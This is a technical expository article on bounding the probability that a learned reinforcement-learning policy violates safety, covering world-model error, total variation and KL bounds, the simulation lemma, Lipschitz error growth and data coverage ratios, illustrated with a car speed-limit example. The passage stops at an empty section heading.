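# Safety Bounds for Learned Policies: World-Model Error, Projection Error and State Coverage

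## Learned policies, world models and the probability of an unsafe event

A safety bound for a learned policy is an upper limit on the probability that a machine running that policy does something unsafe. The policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Trial and error is dangerous on a real road, so engineers often train the program in a learned simulation of its surroundings, called a world model, or use the simulation to check a finished policy. Both methods give the probability of an unsafe event in the simulation. To bound the probability in the real world, engineers add an allowance for how the simulation and the real world can differ.

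### States, actions and runs

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states and a reward for each step. The transition probability is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

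Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, illustrate their method with a car on a straight road, and the same car will serve here. Its state is a position $x$ and a speed $v$, its action is an acceleration $a$, and at each step

$$x' = x + 0.1v, \qquad v' = v + 0.1a + w, \qquad -0.01 \le w \le 0.01 .$$

The speed limit is 1, so every state with $v > 1$ is unsafe. Anderson and colleagues need only the limits on the noise $w$, but calculating probabilities also requires its distribution. We therefore assume that $w$ is uniform between those limits and independent from step to step.

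A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Take a simple one without any randomness: accelerate at 0.9 while the speed is below 0.95, and otherwise coast ($a = 0$). Once the policy is fixed, so is the probability of every possible run of $H$ steps. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a product:

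$$\Pr(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_H) = \rho(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

For continuous quantities such as speed, densities replace probabilities. The policy determines the factors $\pi$, and the car's physics determines the factors $P$. Changing either at any step changes the distribution over whole runs.

### The violation probability

The violation probability is the chance that a run of $H$ steps enters an unsafe state at least once:

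$$p_H(\pi, P) = \Pr_{\pi, P}\big(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for at least one } t \in \{1, \dots, H\}\big).$$

Suppose the car starts at speed 0.9 and drives for two steps. The policy first accelerates, which brings the speed to 0.99 plus a noise term, for a total of at most 1. Then the car coasts, and its speed becomes 0.99 plus two noise terms. It breaks the limit of 1 if those terms add up to more than 0.01, which happens with probability $p_2 = 0.125$.

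Anderson and colleagues work out which pairs of accelerations keep the car within the limit whatever the noise: the first may be at most 0.9, and the two may sum to at most 0.8. Accelerating at 0.8 and then coasting therefore has a two-step violation probability $p_2$ of zero, as does accelerating at 0.9 and then braking at 0.1. But if the car keeps coasting near the limit, noise accumulates, and a policy with $p_2 = 0$ can easily exceed the limit over a hundred steps.

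Safe reinforcement learning often constrains this probability. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the problem as maximizing reward while keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon at or below a given $\delta$. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call this a joint chance constraint, "joint" because it covers all the steps of a run at once.

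### Expected cost is a different demand

Much of the field works with another constraint. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to the MDP a cost for each step and a budget $d$ for the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The cost may also depend on the action. If $c$ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the left-hand side is the average number of unsafe steps per run.

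A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and fail a limit on violation probability, or the reverse, so neither constraint is always stricter. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, the budget is 0.5 unsafe steps on average, and the largest acceptable violation probability is 2 per cent. A car that breaks the speed limit for a single step in 40 per cent of its runs has an expected cost of 0.4, which is within budget, but its violation probability of 40 per cent is twenty times too high. A second car speeds for 80 steps in 1 per cent of its runs and never speeds in the others. Its violation probability of 1 per cent is acceptable, but its expected cost of 0.8 is over budget. The violation probability is the quantity to limit for an event like a collision, where even one is too many. The expected cost may be the better choice for exposure to something like noise or heat, which does harm in proportion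 to its duration.

The violation probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, as Wachi and colleagues prove, because every run with a violation contains at least one unsafe step. A budget of $d = 0.02$ would therefore guarantee a violation probability of at most 2 per cent. The second car would exceed this budget, even though its violation probability is only 1 per cent. Mestres and colleagues point out that the guarantee weakens when the sum is discounted so that later unsafe steps count for less, as is common in training. By their formula, a discount factor of 0.99 over 101 time points weakens a nominal 2 per cent guarantee to about 3.4 per cent.

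Many methods still use expected cost, largely because it is convenient. It has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train as usual, whereas the joint chance constraint is hard to optimise directly. Even Mestres and colleagues, whose theory covers the chance constraint, use a discounted expected cost in their experiments. They design that cost so that a policy within budget also meets the chance constraint, although discounting weakens this guarantee. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) consider the CMDP often inappropriate where safety is critical, because it enforces safety only in expectation. The distinction also matters when reading results. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves safety throughout learning in the sense that the expected cost stays within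 budget in every episode, which does not guarantee that every run is free of violations.

### What a world model is for

So far the transition probabilities $P$ have been known, but in practice the engineer has to estimate them. A world model is a predictor $\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)$ of the next state, fitted to recorded transitions. For the car, it could be as simple as $v' = v + \hat{b}a + w$, with the single number $\hat{b}$ estimated from logged drives. Much larger world models use neural networks to generate video of a street in response to steering commands.

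*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of a world model. A planner can use the model to compare possible courses of action while the machine is running. A learning algorithm can train a policy on imagined runs, after which the policy may no longer need the model. An evaluator can test a finished policy in the model. Anderson and colleagues use one model for both training and safety. Their algorithm collects real transitions, fits a model to everything collected so far and improves the policy inside that model. It then repeats the cycle, collecting more data in the real environment with a shield, a runtime check that replaces actions that are unsafe according to the model.

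We estimate $p_H(\pi, \hat{P})$ by simulating many runs of the policy in the model and taking the share that are ever unsafe. Each run begins from a randomly drawn starting state. At each of the $H$ steps, the policy chooses an action and we sample the next state from the model. Suppose the fit for the car gives $\hat{b} = 0.09$ instead of the true 0.1. If the policy accelerates at 0.9 and then coasts, about a dozen of 10,000 simulated two-step runs will break the limit. An engineer who trusts the model will put the violation probability near 0.1 per cent.

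To avoid relying on a single fitted model, Vignola and colleagues draw many models that are plausible given prior knowledge and the data, and require the policy to meet a tightened cost constraint in all of them.

### Measuring how far two distributions are apart

The real car and the modelled car have the same states, actions and policy and differ in their transition probabilities, so comparing them takes a distance between probability distributions. The one that fits safety most directly is total variation distance, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, use to compare a true world with a learned one:

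$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_{B} |P(B) - Q(B)| .$$

Here $B$ ranges over all events, so the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time differ by 0.1 in the probability of heads and by 0.1 in the probability of tails, so their total variation distance is 0.1. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. "The car breaks the limit at some point" is an event, so if the distributions over whole runs in the model and in the world are within 0.01 of each other, the two violation probabilities differ by at most 0.01.

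For the car at speed 0.9 and acceleration 0.9, the true next speed is uniform between 0.98 and 1.00, and the model's prediction is uniform between 0.971 and 0.991. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.45, although their averages differ by only 0.009. When the car coasts, the distance is 0 because the error in $\hat{b}$ has no effect.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference in another way, by the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

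$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The KL divergence from the fair coin to the biased one is $0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204$. In the other direction it is 0.0201, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the strict sense. It is infinite whenever $P$ allows an outcome that $Q$ rules out, as happens with the car, where the model gives zero probability to a next speed of 0.995. KL divergence is useful in practice because fitting a model by maximum likelihood, the standard way to train one, amounts to minimizing an estimate of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model.

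Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)} .$$

For the fair and the biased coin, the right-hand side is 0.101, just above the true distance of 0.1. The bound can be much looser for rare events. Two coins that land heads with probability 0.001 and 0.01 are 0.009 apart, but Pinsker's inequality (with the rarer coin as $P$) only shows that they are within 0.058. This looseness matters when the event is a violation that should be rare. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined version for small probabilities. Pinsker's inequality also gives no information once the divergence reaches 2, because the bound is then at least 1 and total variation never exceeds 1. For that range, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends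 the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}}$, whose bound stays below 1 for any finite divergence.

### How a certificate from the model can fail in the world

A certificate here is a statement that, in the model, a policy has a violation probability of at most $\delta$ over $H$ steps. A certificate can be correct and still mislead about the real car, for three reasons.

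With $\hat{b} = 0.09$, the policy that accelerates at 0.9 breaks the limit in one modelled run out of 800, but in one run out of eight in the real car. The model underestimates the risk by 99 per cent, even though its error is smaller than the noise, because the policy drives so close to the limit. The size of the error alone does not determine its effect. Zhu and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse a model's ranking of two actions, and that a total variation distance of 1 can leave the value of every policy exactly right.

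Prediction errors caused by rare events are especially hard to eliminate. Suppose each step has a one in a thousand chance of a gust from behind that adds 0.2 to the speed. A log of 1,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such gust, yet a drive of 100 steps has a 9.5 per cent chance of meeting at least one. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove that no sample size computed only from the number of states, the number of actions and the desired confidence is enough to learn a certificate that a policy will reach a target with probability 1, because a decisive transition can be arbitrarily rare. Knowing a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability removes this obstacle, but that limit must come from outside the data.

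The deployed policy can differ from the certified one. Suppose the model is perfect and the certified policy accelerates at 0.8 and then coasts, with a two-step violation probability of zero. The car's motor controller accepts only multiples of 0.3, so it rounds the command to 0.9. The violation probability is then 1/8, which no improvement to the model would have revealed. Further training after certification can also make the deployed policy differ, as can a safety layer that only approximates the nearest safe action.

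Finally, the policy can reach unfamiliar states. Suppose the logs come from cautious drivers who never went above 0.8, and that the engine responds more strongly above 0.85, where the coefficient is 0.12. The model fits every recorded step with $\hat{b} = 0.1$, and the policy that accelerates at 0.8 is certified as safe using the model. On the road, at speed 0.9, that policy has a 30 per cent probability of breaking the limit on the first step. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, for video-generating world models used to test driving policies. Such a model is reliable only for the situations and actions produced by the behaviour policy, which is the policy that collected the data. They call the shortfall the action-coverage gap. Realistic images don't guarantee this reliability. Of the two driving models they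 compared, the one with the better image quality was worse at following the commanded actions.

More data from the same cautious drivers would not help, because many different engines could have produced the same logs. Vignola and colleagues state more generally that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. They assume that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of a prior model, which makes it possible to draw some conclusions about speeds nobody has driven.

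## From one-step prediction error to the probability of a violation

A model can predict single steps well and still give the wrong violation probability, because an error at any step can change everything that follows. To isolate this effect, suppose that the world and the model share the same policy $\pi$ and the same starting states, so that only the transition probabilities $P$ and $\hat P$ differ. The one-step error at state $s$ and action $a$ is the total variation distance

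$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big),$$

and the model error $\varepsilon_m$ is an upper limit on it.

### Two runs side by side

The proof relies on a coupling, which is a way of drawing two random outcomes together so that each keeps its own distribution. We can couple the fair coin and the 60 per cent coin from the previous section by drawing one random number between 0 and 1. The fair coin shows heads if the number is below 0.5, and the biased coin shows heads if it is below 0.6. Each coin keeps its own probability of heads, and they disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The probability of this is 0.1, which is their total variation distance. Every pair of distributions has a coupling in which the outcomes differ with probability equal to the total variation distance.

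Now start a real run and a modelled run in the same state. While they remain together, give both the same action and draw their next states from the coupling, so that they separate with probability $\varepsilon(s_t, a_t)$. Once they have separated, let each continue on its own. If the runs never separate in $H$ steps, they are identical, and either both are safe or both contain a violation. The two violation probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the probability of separating:

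$$\big|p_H(\pi,P) - p_H(\pi,\hat P)\big| \;\le\; \Pr(\text{separation within } H \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The sum adds up the chances that the runs separate at each step. Because the runs visit the same states until they separate, the inequality also holds if we average over modelled runs instead of real ones.

If the error is at most $\varepsilon_m$ at every state and action, the runs stay together at each step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_m$, so

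$$\big|p_H(\pi,P) - p_H(\pi,\hat P)\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon_m)^H \;\le\; H\varepsilon_m .$$

For $\varepsilon_m = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the middle expression is 0.095 and the simpler one on the right is 0.1. A policy that has a 1 per cent probability of violating the limit in such a model could have a 10.5 per cent probability of violating it in the world. Guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 2 per cent over 100 steps requires a model error of about 0.0002 or less, even if the policy never violates the limit in the model.

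The bound can be loose. For the car with $\hat b = 0.09$, which accelerates at 0.9 and then coasts, the one-step errors are 0.45 and 0, so the bound is 0.45, but the actual difference between the violation probabilities is 0.124. The bound from the coupling argument must cover the worst case, in which every time the real and modelled runs separate, the real run goes on to a violation and the modelled run does not.

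An exact formula shows what the bound leaves out. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives it for expected rewards. For violations, let each run end at its first unsafe state, and let $u_t(s)$ be the real probability that a run in state $s$ at time $t$ is unsafe or becomes so by step $H$. Then

$$p_H(\pi,P) - p_H(\pi,\hat P) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s_t,a_t) - \hat P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\, u_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

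A prediction error affects the probability of a violation only if it shifts probability between next states that carry different risks. After the car's first step, the remaining risk lies between 0 and 0.5, which reduces the bound from 0.45 to 0.225. However, using this formula requires some knowledge of $u$, which depends on the unknown world.

### A pit that the model lacks

In general, no bound smaller than $1-(1-\varepsilon_m)^H$ holds. Suppose the real machine has probability $\varepsilon_m$ of falling into a pit at each step, and the model contains no pit. The one-step error is then exactly $\varepsilon_m$, and the violation probability is 0 in the model but $1-(1-\varepsilon_m)^H$ in the world.

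Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound and show that it is tight, using a chain with the same structure as the pit. Their result covers continuous states and every event that depends only on the first $H$ steps. It also limits how well an observer can tell the world from the model. If a fair coin decides whether the world or the model produces a 100-step run, and $\varepsilon_m = 0.001$, an observer who sees the run can guess its source correctly with probability at most 0.548.

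They test the method on a small weather model, dividing humidity into 1,000 intervals and calculating the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days. Their theorem for this grid limits the one-step error to 0.002, so the three-day error could be as large as 0.006, although they quote 0.003. The actual error was 0.0004.

The time limit is essential because, in the world with the pit, the machine eventually falls in with probability 1, however small $\varepsilon_m$ is. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) finds that without a time limit, the probabilities of reaching a given state can differ greatly between two nearly identical systems. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield also checks only a finite horizon when it uses an estimated model.

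### Error at every state and error on average

Limiting the error at every state and action is a strong requirement. The car's model has an error of 0.5 at full acceleration ($a = 1$), and with $\varepsilon_m = 0.5$ the bound is practically 1 after ten steps. But if the car accelerates once at 0.9 and then coasts for 99 steps, the model has an error only at the first step, so the sum of expected errors is 0.45 however long the car coasts.

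If the error at each step is at most $\varepsilon_m$ only on average over real runs, the bound weakens slightly, from $1-(1-\varepsilon_m)^H$ to $H\varepsilon_m$. The weaker bound is needed because the pit could become more dangerous over time, so that a machine still outside it after $t$ steps falls in at the next step with probability $\varepsilon_m/(1-t\varepsilon_m)$. The model is correct for machines already in the pit, so the average error stays at $\varepsilon_m$, and the probability of having fallen in by step $H$ is exactly $H\varepsilon_m$.

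Much more importantly, the one-step prediction error must be averaged over runs of the policy under evaluation, either in the world or in the model. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives a counterexample in which accuracy on one policy's runs does not bound the error in another policy's estimated value.

An average of the KL divergence can give a much better bound than an average of the total variation distance. Suwandi's proofs use the fact that the divergence between whole runs is the sum of the expected one-step divergences, so Pinsker's inequality can be applied once to the sum. If the average one-step divergence is at most $d$, the violation probabilities then differ by at most $\sqrt{Hd/2}$. With $d = 2 \times 10^{-6}$ and $H = 100$, this is 0.01. Applying Pinsker's inequality at each step would give an error of 0.001 per step and a total of 0.1.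 The pit example is consistent with this bound because the divergence is infinite when the model assigns the pit zero probability.

### The simulation lemma and its discounted form

In reinforcement learning, bounds of this kind go back to the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, to determine how well an exploring program must know its surroundings before it can predict the return of a policy. Their lemma requires every single transition probability to be accurate. To predict a $T$-step return to within $\varepsilon$ in an environment with $N$ states, each entry must be accurate to the order of

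$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The square comes from their method of proof. They set aside transitions so rare that a run is unlikely to use any of them. For the others, they convert the absolute error in each probability into a relative one, which compounds over $T$ steps.

The formula requires far more accuracy than the coupling argument does. Suppose a run has a return of 1 if it ever becomes unsafe and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula requires entries accurate to about $10^{-12}$, ignoring constant factors. With the coupling argument, $2 \times 10^{-6}$ is enough, since 1,000 such errors add up to a total variation distance of at most 0.001. Kearns and Singh only needed the requirement to grow polynomially. Later work replaced the condition on single entries with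 one on whole distributions.

Model-based reinforcement learning usually applies the lemma to discounted rewards. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bound the difference between the discounted return $\eta$ in the world and $\hat\eta$ in the model. If the policy is the one that collected the data, their bound becomes

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \hat\eta[\pi] - \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}\, \varepsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

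where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\varepsilon_m$ the largest average error at any time step. After $t$ steps, the distributions over states are at most $t\varepsilon_m$ apart, so the expected rewards at that step differ by at most $2r_{\max}t\varepsilon_m$. Weighting these differences by $\gamma^t$ and adding them up gives the formula. Their full theorem has further terms for a policy that has changed since the data were collected.

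This error grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this quadratic growth a major issue for model learning. The error in a violation probability grows only linearly, because a run that goes wrong early can collect wrong rewards at every later step but counts as at most one violation. With $\varepsilon_m = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the violation probability can be wrong by at most 0.095, while the expected number of unsafe steps can be wrong by nearly 5.

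Janner and colleagues consider their bound too pessimistic to guide training, so they run the model for only a few steps at a time, starting from states the machine has visited. For runs of $k$ steps, the model's contribution to the error falls to $2r_{\max}k\varepsilon_m/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_m = 0.001$ and a largest reward of 1, this contribution is 0.2 for single-step runs, compared with 19.8 for full runs. Short runs are useful for training, but certifying 100 steps in the model still requires predicting all 100.

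Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed an error in how earlier proofs count probability. Those proofs allow the model to misplace a further $\varepsilon_m$ of the probability at every step, so that over a long horizon it misplaces more than all of it. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two state distributions, which keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon_m$ of its size at each step. When the model has the correct rewards and these lie between 0 and 1, the values differ by at most

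$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_m)} .$$

The table compares the bounds for $\gamma = 0.99$, where the total discounted reward lies between 0 and 100.

| Model error $\varepsilon_m$ | Janner and colleagues' form, $\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | Usual simulation lemma, $\frac{\gamma\varepsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | Overlap bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
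| 0.01 | 198 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 990 | 495 | 83.2 |

For small errors, the improvement is slight, because the usual lemma is the best possible linear approximation to the overlap bound. For larger errors, the older formulas exceed 100 and become vacuous. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight using a two-state example. In one environment, the agent stays in the first state and receives a reward forever. In the other, it has some chance at each step of moving to a state with no value. This example has the same structure as the earlier pit example. Bian and Abate derived the same factor, $(1-\varepsilon_m)^t$, seven years earlier for verifying probabilistic systems.

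### Why total variation fails for precise machines

Total variation distance does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose the car had no noise and the model used $\hat b = 0.0999$. At speed 0.9 and acceleration 0.9, the next speed is 0.99 and the model predicts 0.98991. These differ, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous after one step.

Noise lowers the measured error. The same prediction has an error of only 0.0045 when the noise is between −0.01 and 0.01, but 0.45 when the noise is a hundred times smaller, so the more precise machine gets the worse guarantee. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection with an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a constant $c_1$ and a model that uses a slightly different constant $c_2$. The KL divergence between the two is infinite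 and the total variation distance is 1, however close the constants are.

### Allowing a tolerance

One way to repair the bound is to accept predictions that are nearly right. Anderson and colleagues assume that the model's prediction $M(s,a)$ lies within a distance $e$ of the true next state, except with probability at most $\delta_M$:

$$\Pr\big(\|s' - M(s,a)\| > e\big) \le \delta_M .$$

The certificate must then hold at every step for every next state within $e$ of the prediction. The run is safe if all $H$ predictions are within this tolerance, which happens with probability at least $(1-\delta_M)^H$, so the probability of a violation is at most $1-(1-\delta_M)^H$.

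To keep the probability of a violation over $H$ steps at or below a target $\delta$, we need $\delta_M \le 1-(1-\delta)^{1/H}$, which is roughly $\delta/H$. Anderson and colleagues print a different condition, $\delta_M < 1-(1-\delta)/\exp(H-1)$, which cannot be right because it would allow $\delta_M$ to be almost 1 when $H=100$.

For accelerations between −1 and 1, the model with $\hat b = 0.09$ predicts the car's next speed to within 0.02, noise included, so $e = 0.02$ and $\delta_M = 0$. Starting from speed 0.9, a certificate for two steps requires

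$$0.9 + 0.09a_0 + 0.02 \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 + 0.09(a_0+a_1) + 0.04 \le 1 .$$

The two accelerations may therefore sum to at most 0.67, compared with 0.8 if the car were known perfectly. The certificate is still correct with the inaccurate model, but the car has to drive somewhat more slowly. The one-in-a-thousand gusts from the previous section would be counted in $\delta_M$ instead of $e$, and the guarantee over 100 steps would weaken from certainty to a probability of 90.5 per cent.

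*Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) covers both the tolerance and total variation in one framework. It couples two systems so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their states still satisfy a chosen relation after each step. If the relation is equality, the smallest possible $\delta$ is the total variation distance. If the relation is "within $e$ of each other", $\delta$ only has to cover the probability of errors larger than $e$. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) describes $\delta$ as the amount of probability that cannot be coupled into the relation.

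### How small errors grow

In the car example, the allowance grew from 0.02 after one step to 0.04 after two. How fast such errors grow depends on whether the dynamics pull nearby states together or push them apart. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $L$. Let $F$ be the real next-state function under the policy and $\hat F$ the modelled one, and suppose they never differ by more than $e$. If $F$ has constant $L$, the distance $d_t$ between the real and modelled states satisfies

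$$d_{t+1} \le \|F(s_t) - F(\hat s_t)\| + \|F(\hat s_t) - \hat F(\hat s_t)\| \le L d_t + e .$$

Starting from $d_0 = 0$, this gives

$$d_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1} \quad (L \ne 1),$$

and $d_H \le He$ if $L = 1$. For $e = 0.01$ and $H = 20$, the drift is at most 0.2 when $L = 1$ and 0.57 when $L = 1.1$. With $L = 0.9$, it never exceeds 0.1, however long the run.

Enlarging the unsafe set by the largest possible drift turns this into a safety bound. If the modelled run stays outside the enlarged set, the real run stays outside the original one. This also holds with random noise, provided the coupling gives both runs the same noise. The probability of a real violation is then at most the probability that a modelled run enters the enlarged set. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes the general construction, in which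 expanding an event gives an upper bound on its probability and contracting it gives a lower bound.

For the car that accelerates at 0.9 and then coasts, the model's error is 0.009 at the first step and zero at the second, and $L = 1$. The enlarged unsafe set starts at 0.991. A modelled run enters it with probability 0.125, which equals the real violation probability. Total variation gave a bound of 0.45 on only the difference between the real and modelled violation probabilities.

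The Lipschitz bound loses this advantage when the dynamics amplify errors. With $L = 1.1$, $e = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the margin must be about 1,380. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents the Lipschitz approach as a way to control compounding error, but this requires $L$ to be close to 1 or below it. The total variation bound grows at most linearly with the horizon whatever the dynamics, so it can be the better choice for a noisy, unstable machine.

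The constant must describe the machine and the policy together. Asadi and colleagues prove their bound for a fixed sequence of actions, but a policy reacts to the state and can magnify small differences. The policy from the previous section accelerates at 0.9 below a speed of 0.95 and otherwise coasts. It takes the car from speeds of 0.949 and 0.951 to 1.039 and 0.951 (before noise). Because the acceleration jumps at 0.95, no finite $L$ exists. A policy that steers smoothly towards speed 0.8, with $a = -2(v-0.8)$, shrinks differences in speed instead. It gives $L = 0.8$ for the speed, so the drift cannot exceed $5e$. In *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the error bound for deterministic transitions includes separate Lipschitz constants for the average and the spread of the policy's actions.

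Relying on average error is also riskier when error is measured as a distance than when it is measured as total variation. Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between paired outcomes under any coupling. Their formula for the drift has the same form as the one above, and it requires only that either the world or the model have the constant $L$. But an average error of 0.01 could mean that one prediction in every hundred is off by 1. If $e$ limits only this average and $L = 1$, the probability that the coupled runs ever drift apart by $m$ or more is at most $He/m$, by Doob's maximal inequality. With $e = 0.01$ and $H = 20$, keeping that probability to 2 per cent requires a margin of 10. If every single error is at most 0.01, a margin of 0.2 is enough.

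## States the policy visits but the training data do not cover

The bound in the previous section averages the model's one-step error over runs of the policy under evaluation, $\pi$. Before deployment, engineers can usually measure that error only on data from the behaviour policy $\beta$, so they need to know how much larger it can be under $\pi$.

### The coverage ratio

Let $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ be the occupancy of $\pi$, the real probability that it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The coverage ratio compares this with the occupancy of the behaviour policy:

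$$\kappa = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)}{d_t^\beta(s,a)},$$

where 0/0 counts as 0 and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity. The expected error over deployed runs is then at most $\kappa$ times the expected error over training runs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)] = \sum_{t,s,a} \frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)}{d_t^\beta(s,a)}\, d_t^\beta(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a) \;\le\; \kappa \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)].$$

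By the coupling argument, the left-hand side bounds the difference between the real and modelled violation probabilities, so the right-hand side does too.

Suppose drivers at speed 0.9 accelerate at 0.9 in 1 per cent of cases and otherwise coast. The model with $\hat b = 0.09$ has an error of 0.45 when the car accelerates and 0 when it coasts, so its average error on the drivers' data is 0.0045. For a policy that always accelerates at this point, $\kappa = 1/0.01 = 100$, and the model's error is 0.45, which is 100 times the training error. No smaller multiplier works in general, because all of the model's error may occur at the state and action with the largest ratio.

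*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) proves the inequality for any non-negative error and calls the ratio the concentrability coefficient, its usual name in the field. Older theory required a finite ratio for every policy, which is possible only with data on all states and actions (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A certificate needs a finite ratio only for the policy it covers.

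If a policy can reach even one state-action pair that is missing from the data, $\kappa$ is infinite. The model's prediction for that pair does not affect the training error, so the training error can be 0 while the deployed error is positive, and then no finite multiple of the training error bounds the deployed error. The cautious drivers from the first section never went above 0.8, so $\kappa$ is infinite for any policy that takes the car to 0.9.

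If the model and the world follow the same rules at every step, we can lower the ratio by comparing total expected visits over the whole run. A state that $\pi$ reaches at step 3 and $\beta$ only at step 30 then counts as covered. Assumptions about the form of the dynamics can help even more. For linear functions, Jiang and Xie replace $\kappa$ with a coefficient that stays finite as long as the data vary in every direction that the policy uses. If one coefficient $b$ describes the engine at all speeds, data with an acceleration of 0.3 can be used to predict the effect of an acceleration of 0.9. The squared error in the predicted average speed is nine times as large at 0.9 as at 0.3, but it is finite even though $\kappa$ is infinite. The engine that responds more strongly above 0.85 breaks this assumption.

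### Coverage over long runs

The ratio can grow exponentially with the length of a run. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which each of $A$ actions leads to a new state at each of $H$ steps, which gives $A^H$ possible paths. In any dataset, at least one path has no more than a $1/A^H$ share of the data. The policy that follows that path has a ratio of at least $A^H$, which is more than a million with two actions and 20 steps.

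Environments with few states are easier to cover, because different paths lead back to the same states. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compare an arbitrary policy with one that chooses actions uniformly at random. With $A$ actions and $S$ states, the arbitrary policy is at most $A^{\min(t+1,\,S)}$ times as likely as the random one to be in a given state and take a given action after $t$ steps. With two actions and ten states, this ratio never exceeds 1,024, however long the run.

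The exact value of $\kappa$ is usually unknown, because occupancies depend on the real transition probabilities. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends approximate diagnostics, such as estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) instead assumes a known upper limit on the ratio for an optimal policy.

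### Charging for unfamiliar branches by their probability

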